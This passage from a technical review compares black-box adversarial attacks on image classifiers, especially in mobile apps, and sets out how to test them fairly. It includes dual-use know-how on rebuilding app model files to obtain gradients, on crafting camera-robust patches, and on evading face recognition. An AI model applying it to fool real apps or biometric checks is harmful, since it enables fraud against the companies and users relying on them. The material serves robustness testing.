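The figures don't predict success on a real app, whose classes and training images would usually differ from ImageNet's. The success formula also counts every wrong label, apparently including mistakes the target would have made on the original image. BlackboxBench lists 71.9% accuracy for its own MobileNet-v2 on ImageNet, so ordinary errors could make up a noticeable part of I-FGSM's 33.6%.

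### Using a few queries to improve transfer

The leading query-based methods use surrogates, and *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reported that combining surrogates with a few queries outperformed both transfer attacks and earlier query-based attacks. Its method, BASES, attacks a weighted set of up to 20 surrogates together. After each query, it adjusts the weights according to the target's scores and generates a new image. It searches over at most 20 weights instead of every pixel value, and its targeted attacks took three queries on average, at least 30 times fewer than earlier methods.

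*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of attack in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The settings varied in how closely the surrogates matched the targets, and some targets were trained to resist attack. The tests also included baselines that attacked the surrogates without using the target's outputs. Refining the attacks with queries to the target brought little or no benefit, and the methods did poorly in the harder settings.

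This finding is more compatible with BlackboxBench than it seems. Methods such as MCG can lead a ranking because their surrogates already match the target well, even if the later queries add little. Running the same surrogates without feedback, as Brau and colleagues did, would show how much the queries add. For an app with unusual classes, three queries may not make up for a poor surrogate.

### Targets with defenses

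Adversarial training is especially effective against transfer attacks. *RobustBlack* tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet against eight defenses, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. One of the strongest transfer attacks, LGV, collects many versions of a surrogate model by continuing its training. Its success rate fell from 87.39% on an undefended network to 2.17% on a network with a defense from 2020.

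Part of the problem is a mismatch between surrogate and target. Adversarially trained surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points across attacks and targets. In one case, the success rate of BASES rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt was a better surrogate than an ordinary ResNet-50, even though the ordinary ResNet-50 was closer to the target in design. They suggest that adversarial training changes which spatial frequencies (coarser or finer image patterns) a network relies on.

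The effect on query-based attacks depends on the defense. These are untargeted results from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard under ℓ∞:

| Attack | No defense | Adversarial training | Random noise on each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 98.6% | 53.4% | 81.2% |
| NES | 99.8% | 21.8% | 94.2% |
| RayS | 100% | 79% | 75% |
| HopSkipJump | 91% | 55% | 49% |

Of the four attacks, RayS does best against adversarial training and NES does worst. When random noise is added to each input, NES does best, possibly because it averages many answers before each step, whereas one misleading label can make RayS discard a good pattern.

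The middle column may be wrong, though. Zheng and colleagues list the adversarially trained network's accuracy on unaltered photos as 60.75%, which is oddly low given that another adversarially trained network of the same design scores 89.69%. The lower figure looks more like accuracy under attack. If so, the network still classified about 61% of the images correctly under an earlier attack, presumably at the 8/255 budget used in training. RayS could then hardly have fooled it on 79% of the images it classified correctly, using a slightly smaller budget of 0.03.

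There is less evidence from mobile models. Deng and colleagues applied two forms of adversarial training to 20 of their Android models. The attacks' average success rate fell from 93.0% to 60.5% with one form and to 50.4% with the other, a much larger drop than from changing the images before classification. But all the attacks in this test were white-box, so the result can't be used to rank the three black-box families.

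If developers adopted adversarial training, the success rate of transfer attacks from ordinary public networks would probably fall the most. Deng and colleagues saw no sign of such defenses in the apps they collected, so results on defended networks are more useful as a warning about future apps than as an estimate for current ones.

### Live services

A cloud service is a harder test in some ways because the attacker can't control how it processes the image. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) still reported almost 90% success against services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, using a transfer attack and only two queries per image.

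Later laboratory results looked just as alarming, and some papers reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, attacked cloud services directly and found the methods less effective than those papers suggested. They attribute the difference to several common mistakes that make attacks look more efficient than they are, and recommend testing the service itself rather than a local model.

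A local test that leaves out the service's preprocessing, such as rounding and resizing, can overstate how well an attack works. An attack that needs 500 queries on the local network may need many more on the service, or fail.

Studies can also report very different success rates because they define success differently. Many services return a list of labels instead of one choice from a fixed set. If a service labels a cat photo "cat, pet, animal" before the attack and "pet, animal, cat" after it, one tester could count a success because the top label changed, while another could count a failure because "cat" is still listed. The near-90% result from 2020 therefore can't serve as a general success rate for live services, which may also have changed their models since then.

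### A fair test of all three families

A new study of mobile models could settle more than the Android counts do without being much larger. It would need to fix the following points before the attacks begin:

1. **Models.** Choose them at random from a collection without near-copies, and run every attack on every model. First confirm that each model works in the test system, using clean images and a very large perturbation. Exclude broken models from all three families.

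2. **Images.** Use the same images for every attack on a given model, and only those it already classifies correctly. Some images resist nearly every attack, so giving each attack its own random selection adds needless noise. With 100 images per model, a sample success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. With 400 images, it is about 4.

3. **Access.** State whether the attacker receives all the scores, some of them or only labels, and what pictures and pretrained networks they start with. Suya and colleagues' taxonomy covers these differences. Score-based attacks can't run on models that return only labels, so report those models separately instead of counting them as failures.

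4. **Norm and budget.** Use ℓ∞ for the main comparison, with limits such as 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Check every image after saving it in 8-bit form and passing it through the app's preprocessing.

5. **Methods.** Run at least two from each family. MI-FGSM and RAP would cover an older and a newer transfer attack, ideally with several surrogates. Square Attack and NES would cover two kinds of score-based search, and RayS and HopSkipJump two kinds of decision-based search. Put hybrids such as MCG and CISA in a separate group, and rerun them without the target's feedback.

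6. **Settings.** Tune each method on models outside the test, with the same effort for each. More computation isn't always better. Zheng and colleagues found that MI-FGSM worked best with 10 steps and became less effective with more, unless they also reduced the step size.

Query limits need more care, because the families spend their queries differently. Training a surrogate is a single large cost for each model, while a score-based or decision-based attack pays again for every image. Suppose the surrogate takes 100,000 queries, the most that Deng and colleagues allowed, and the other attacks can use up to 10,000 per image:

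| Adversarial images wanted | Transfer, including surrogate training | Score-based or decision-based, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,001 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100,010 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 100,100 | 1,000,000 |

Transfer with a surrogate trained on queries takes the most queries if the attacker has only one image, but could take a tenth as many as the other attacks for 100 images. A fair report would give the total number of queries for each model and the success rate after 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries per image, with surrogate training queries shown separately. Transfer from a public network uses no training queries and should have its own row.

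Query averages should also include failed attacks. BlackboxBench averages only over successful ones, which makes the Boundary Attack appear to need fewer queries than HopSkipJump on ResNet-50 under ℓ2 (2,103 compared with 2,692). If each failure counts as the full 10,000 queries, the averages rise to about 9,600 for the Boundary Attack and 3,400 for HopSkipJump.

Finally, the study should publish a row for every model, with its clean accuracy, output type, quantization and protection, and the sample success rate of each attack. Readers could then apply a 60% or 80% threshold and see which models each attack defeated. They could also compare attacks on the same models, which the published Android totals mostly don't allow. Suppose exactly one of two attacks succeeded on each of 20 models, and the same attack succeeded on 15 of them. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least that uneven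 would occur only about 4% of the time. The one-model gap in the recount of 68 Android models is much weaker evidence of a difference.

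## Deciding whether a black-box test is the right test

A fair comparison of the three black-box families would not settle whether a tester should run a black-box test at all. On phones, black-box results may understate the risk, because an attacker can often get the model file and rebuild it in a form that provides gradients. They may also overstate the risk, because the attacker still has to get the finished image into someone else's app.

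A black-box test can understate one risk to an app and overstate another. Suppose a black-box attack fools a model on 20% of images and a white-box attack on 90%, but only one adversarial image in ten still works after someone prints it and points a phone at it. The 20% is then far below the 90% that an attacker with the model file could achieve digitally, but about twice the 9% that would succeed in front of a camera.

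### Rebuilding the gradients

In 2024, *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* presented REOM, a tool that turns TensorFlow Lite models back into a form that provides gradients, which Deng and colleagues had called impossible in 2022. REOM converted 226 of 244 models from Google Play apps (92.6%), while existing conversion tools converted 16 (6.6%).

Phone software leaves out backpropagation because apps don't need it, but the model file still contains the network's structure and weights, which are all that backpropagation requires. Rebuilding the network therefore mostly means converting the file's format. REOM turns stored integers back into decimal numbers, replaces operations that exist only in phone software with equivalents that training software supports, and assembles the result as a trainable network. All 18 failures involved custom or outdated operations for which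 the tool found no equivalent.

The rebuilt models behaved much like the originals. When the researchers sent 100 random inputs to both versions of each model, most pairs of outputs differed by less than 0.001 of the output range. On nine classifiers, accuracy on real pictures changed by at most 1.36 percentage points. The researchers consider a copy unsuitable for white-box attacks if the output difference exceeds 0.1, so a tester should compare outputs before relying on the copy's gradients.

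None of this helps an attacker who can't get the file. The researchers found their 244 models by searching for the format's usual file extension, so the 92.6% leaves out models that developers had encrypted or renamed. But Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey of about 210,000 apps in which extraction from the app package worked for 49% of models, or 34% when each distinct model is counted once. Even the lower rate is too high for a developer to assume that attackers won't have the file.

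Obfuscation, which disguises a model's structure and weights, may make the model harder to rebuild. In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues report that one obfuscation tool, DynaMO, cut weight extraction from 98.76% to 52.52% but increased memory use by 28.1%. A disguised model must still give the same answers as the original when it runs, and they point out that this can expose the hidden structure and weights.

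### What the rise from 10% to 89% measures

The best-known result from the REOM study is that attack success rose from 10.23% with a surrogate to 89.03% with a rebuilt model, even though the perturbation was a hundred times smaller. Both figures come from one ImageNet classifier, and the study attacked nine models. The table gives its untargeted PGD results, with averages calculated from the published rates:

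| Perturbation | ImageNet model, surrogate | ImageNet model, rebuilt | Nine-model average, surrogate | Nine-model average, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.56% | 89.03% | 1.2% | 35.9% |
| 0.1 | 5.62% | 96.14% | 4.8% | 51.1% |
| 1.0 | 10.23% | 99.65% | 17.3% | 99.4% |

The ImageNet model was the easiest of the nine to fool at 0.01. Success rates on the others ranged from 0.6% for a sign-language model to 72% for a plant model. When the "hundred times smaller" comparison is repeated for all nine models, the rebuilt version at 0.01 beats the surrogate at 1.0 on five and loses on four.

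At equal perturbation sizes, however, attacks using the rebuilt models succeeded more often than those using surrogates on every model tested. The gap was especially wide for targeted attacks, which at a perturbation size of 1.0 succeeded on an average of 91% of images with the rebuilt models and 3% with surrogates. The researchers attacked only images that the target had classified correctly and tested the finished images on the original phone model, so the rates already include any loss from imperfect conversion.

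The surrogates could have been stronger. The researchers made each one by fine-tuning a public network similar to the target on pictures they had collected. They then attacked it with PGD and the basic iterative method (also called I-FGSM). Both tend to overfit a single surrogate, so adding momentum or using several surrogates would probably have narrowed the gap.

The perturbation sizes are harder to interpret because the study labels them as ℓ2 distances but doesn't state the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 0.01 is so small that after a perturbed 224 by 224 image is saved as an ordinary 8-bit file, at most 26 of its 150,528 values could differ from the original. An 89% success rate at that distance would be surprising, and it would mean the attack works only when fractional pixel values are fed straight to the model.

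If 0.01 is instead the largest change allowed to any pixel value, it permits about two and a half 8-bit steps, and 89% is plausible. But then a limit of 1.0 would let the attacker replace the photo with any image, and the surrogate attack should have succeeded far more than 10% of the time. Neither reading fits all the results. The study is good evidence that attacks using the target's gradients succeed more often than attacks using an ordinary surrogate's, but its success rates aren't comparable with those measured at 16/255.

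### Rebuilding the code around the model

ASTM, the tool that Wu and colleagues used to rebuild their 100 app models, also reconstructs each app's code for preparing images and reading the outputs, which helps avoid preprocessing mistakes. In one of their examples, an object detector expected images of 300 by 300 pixels and gave wrong results at 256 by 256.

The process is also fast once the tool exists. Half of the 100 reconstructions took 17 seconds or less on a desktop computer.

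Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that TIM, apparently a later version of ASTM, found 47% of apps vulnerable, at a scale of 1,250 apps. These figures are probably a mix-up and shouldn't be used as evidence about TIM. The abstract of *TIM* describes 100 models and gives no vulnerability rate, and the rates for ASTM were 56% and 78%, depending on the budget. The 1,250 matches the number of apps on which Ren and Zuo's model-recovery tool worked, and the 47% matches the headline rate in Deng and colleagues' study.

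### Getting the image into someone else's app

Huang and colleagues make the opposite objection, that access to a model is not enough for a working attack. They argue that phone users normally choose an app's input, so an attacker has to either influence that choice or replace the app with a modified version that alters the input. They consider both approaches impractical and easy to detect on someone else's phone.

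Much of the evidence doesn't show that an outsider could get an altered image into a victim's app. Deng et al. and Cao et al. fed their altered images directly to apps on devices they controlled.

But the argument assumes the user wants a correct answer. Someone trying to pass a face check as another person, or to get a forged document accepted, is both the user and the attacker. They choose the image and may also fully control the phone. In that case the victim is the company relying on the app, and a digital test is close to the real situation.

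Users also open pictures that other people send them, usually through a service that compresses or resizes images. This can weaken a perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey that covers perturbations people add to their own photos to avoid face recognition, notes that recompression erases raw pixel noise. Newer methods therefore change spatial frequencies that survive recompression.

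*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) measured how compression and blur affect AI-generated images altered to pass as real. Light JPEG compression helped the detectors slightly, but stronger compression removed that benefit, and the altered images generally still fooled them. This is a reason not to count on compression as protection, although these detectors aren't phone classifiers.

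And users often don't control what is in front of the camera. Huang and colleagues themselves describe an attacker who places marks on traffic signs, although in their example the attacker has also tampered with the model. Wu and colleagues left the models unchanged and designed objects to mislead three real apps:

- **A hot-dog recognizer.** They computed a tablecloth pattern using 50 views of a knife at different sizes and angles. On the patterned cloth, the app's confidence that the knife was a hot dog rose from 0.006 to 0.97.
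- **A navigation app.** A strip of paper tape on the road made the lane detector miss lanes or identify them wrongly. The researchers chose its length and position using 20 photos of the road from different camera positions.
- **A receipt scanner.** They designed a background of crossed dotted lines that interfered with recognition while leaving the receipt readable.

These are demonstrations, with no success rate over many photographs. They also differ from the attacks in the Android counts because a patterned tablecloth is plainly visible and can change pixel values by far more than 16 steps. A model that resists small perturbations could still fail against it.

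### Whether a perturbation survives the camera

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), Biton, Shams and colleagues compared the same adversarial patches before and after printing. A patch is a conspicuous pattern that covers part of an object. The team made patches for five objects, including a cup and a stop sign, and tested them on two object detectors, which both locate and name objects.

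Adding the patches digitally lowered the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66. When the researchers printed the patches on a professional machine costing about $35,000 and photographed them from half a metre away, confidence fell only to 0.90, a drop less than a quarter as large.

Colour changes caused part of the loss. In photos from an iPhone 16, more than 99% of each printed patch's pixels differed from the digital original, some by about 200 or more of the 255 brightness levels.

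Biton and colleagues also blame changes between successive shots. They took four iPhone photos of a still scene at 30-second intervals under constant conditions, and the largest differences anywhere in the image from one photo to the next were 33, 35 and 78 levels. Those maximums exceed the perturbation's 16-level limit, but the published ℓ2 distances imply a much smaller typical difference, about one level or less if the photos had 12 megapixels and about two if they were 1920 by 1080 frames. Noise that small probably wouldn't hide a pattern of 16-level changes, so colour, angle and resizing are likelier obstacles.

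The patches came from standard software with default settings, and attackers can make more effective ones by accounting for the camera. *CAAP* (2026), which attacks palmprint recognition, simulates changes in lighting and sensor noise while it designs the patch. *ISPCloak* (2026) describes other attacks that simulate the camera's internal image processing. Some of these attacks exploit the processing of one camera, so a pattern that works when photographed with one phone may fail with another.

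A real camera can also replace the simulation. Biton and colleagues projected a patch onto an object, photographed it, adjusted the patch and repeated the process. This hid a cup from the detector completely, but the method needs a stationary object, a suitable surface and a clear line of sight.

Displaying a patch on a phone screen avoids the problem of matching printed colours. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) demonstrates patches that a person displays on a phone to evade real face-recognition cameras, without access to the cameras' models.

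An attacker can practise the same way, by pointing their own phone at a screen and recording the app's answers. At two seconds per photo, 10,000 queries would take about five and a half hours. The answers would vary from shot to shot near the decision boundary. This should hinder decision-based attacks in particular, as random input noise did in BlackboxBench.

Most of this evidence concerns patches, and it doesn't show how many of the small whole-image perturbations in the Android study would still work when photographed. A tester can measure this by printing or displaying the original and altered versions of each image and photographing both with several phones. The originals serve as a control. Suppose the app misclassifies 10 of 100 original prints and 28 of the altered ones, including the same 10. The attack's success rate is then 18 of the remaining 90, or 20%, not 28%.

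### Choosing a test

A developer has the trainable network and should start with white-box attacks, then try the resulting images on the version in the app. An outside tester who can lawfully obtain a readable model file can do nearly the same after rebuilding the network from it. Black-box attacks are still useful in both cases, because gradient masking can make a white-box attack fail on a model that Square Attack easily fools.

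Black-box attacks are the only option when no model file is available. They are also the right choice when the question is about an attacker with limited access, such as someone who can query a cloud service but can't see its model.

A pass means the attack's success rate stayed below a limit the tester set beforehand. A pass on fewer images shows less. If an attack fails on all 100 images, its true success rate could still be about 3%. With 20 images, the number Wu and colleagues used for each model, it could be about 14%.

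The conclusion also applies only to the kind of change tested. Passing at 16/255 is little evidence that a classifier can resist conspicuous patches. A poor digital result still matters if a patch fails in front of the camera, because a better-prepared pattern might work.

| Situation | Tests to run | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| The model provides gradients | PGD, with Square Attack as a check for gradient masking; repeat on the version in the app | These attacks rarely succeed within this budget, even with full access |
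| The file is readable but inference-only | Rebuild it, check that the outputs match, run PGD and try the images on the original; also run Square Attack | The same, provided the rebuilt copy matches; otherwise only that the black-box search rarely succeeds |
| No file, but the app returns scores | Square Attack; add NES for targeted attacks if the scores are finely graded | A score-based search of this length rarely succeeds; an attacker with the file might do better |
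| No file, and only hard labels | RayS for an ℓ∞ budget, HopSkipJump for ℓ2 | A label-only search of this length rarely succeeds |
| The attacker can't query the model first | Transfer from several surrogates, including a likely public parent | Images made on these surrogates rarely transfer, which is weak evidence of robustness |
| Other people send the pictures | The strongest digital test available, then delivery through the real messaging or upload service | These images rarely work after this service has processed them |
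| Other people control what the camera sees | Patches designed to survive capture, printed and on screen, with several phones, distances and lighting conditions | These patterns rarely work under the conditions tested |
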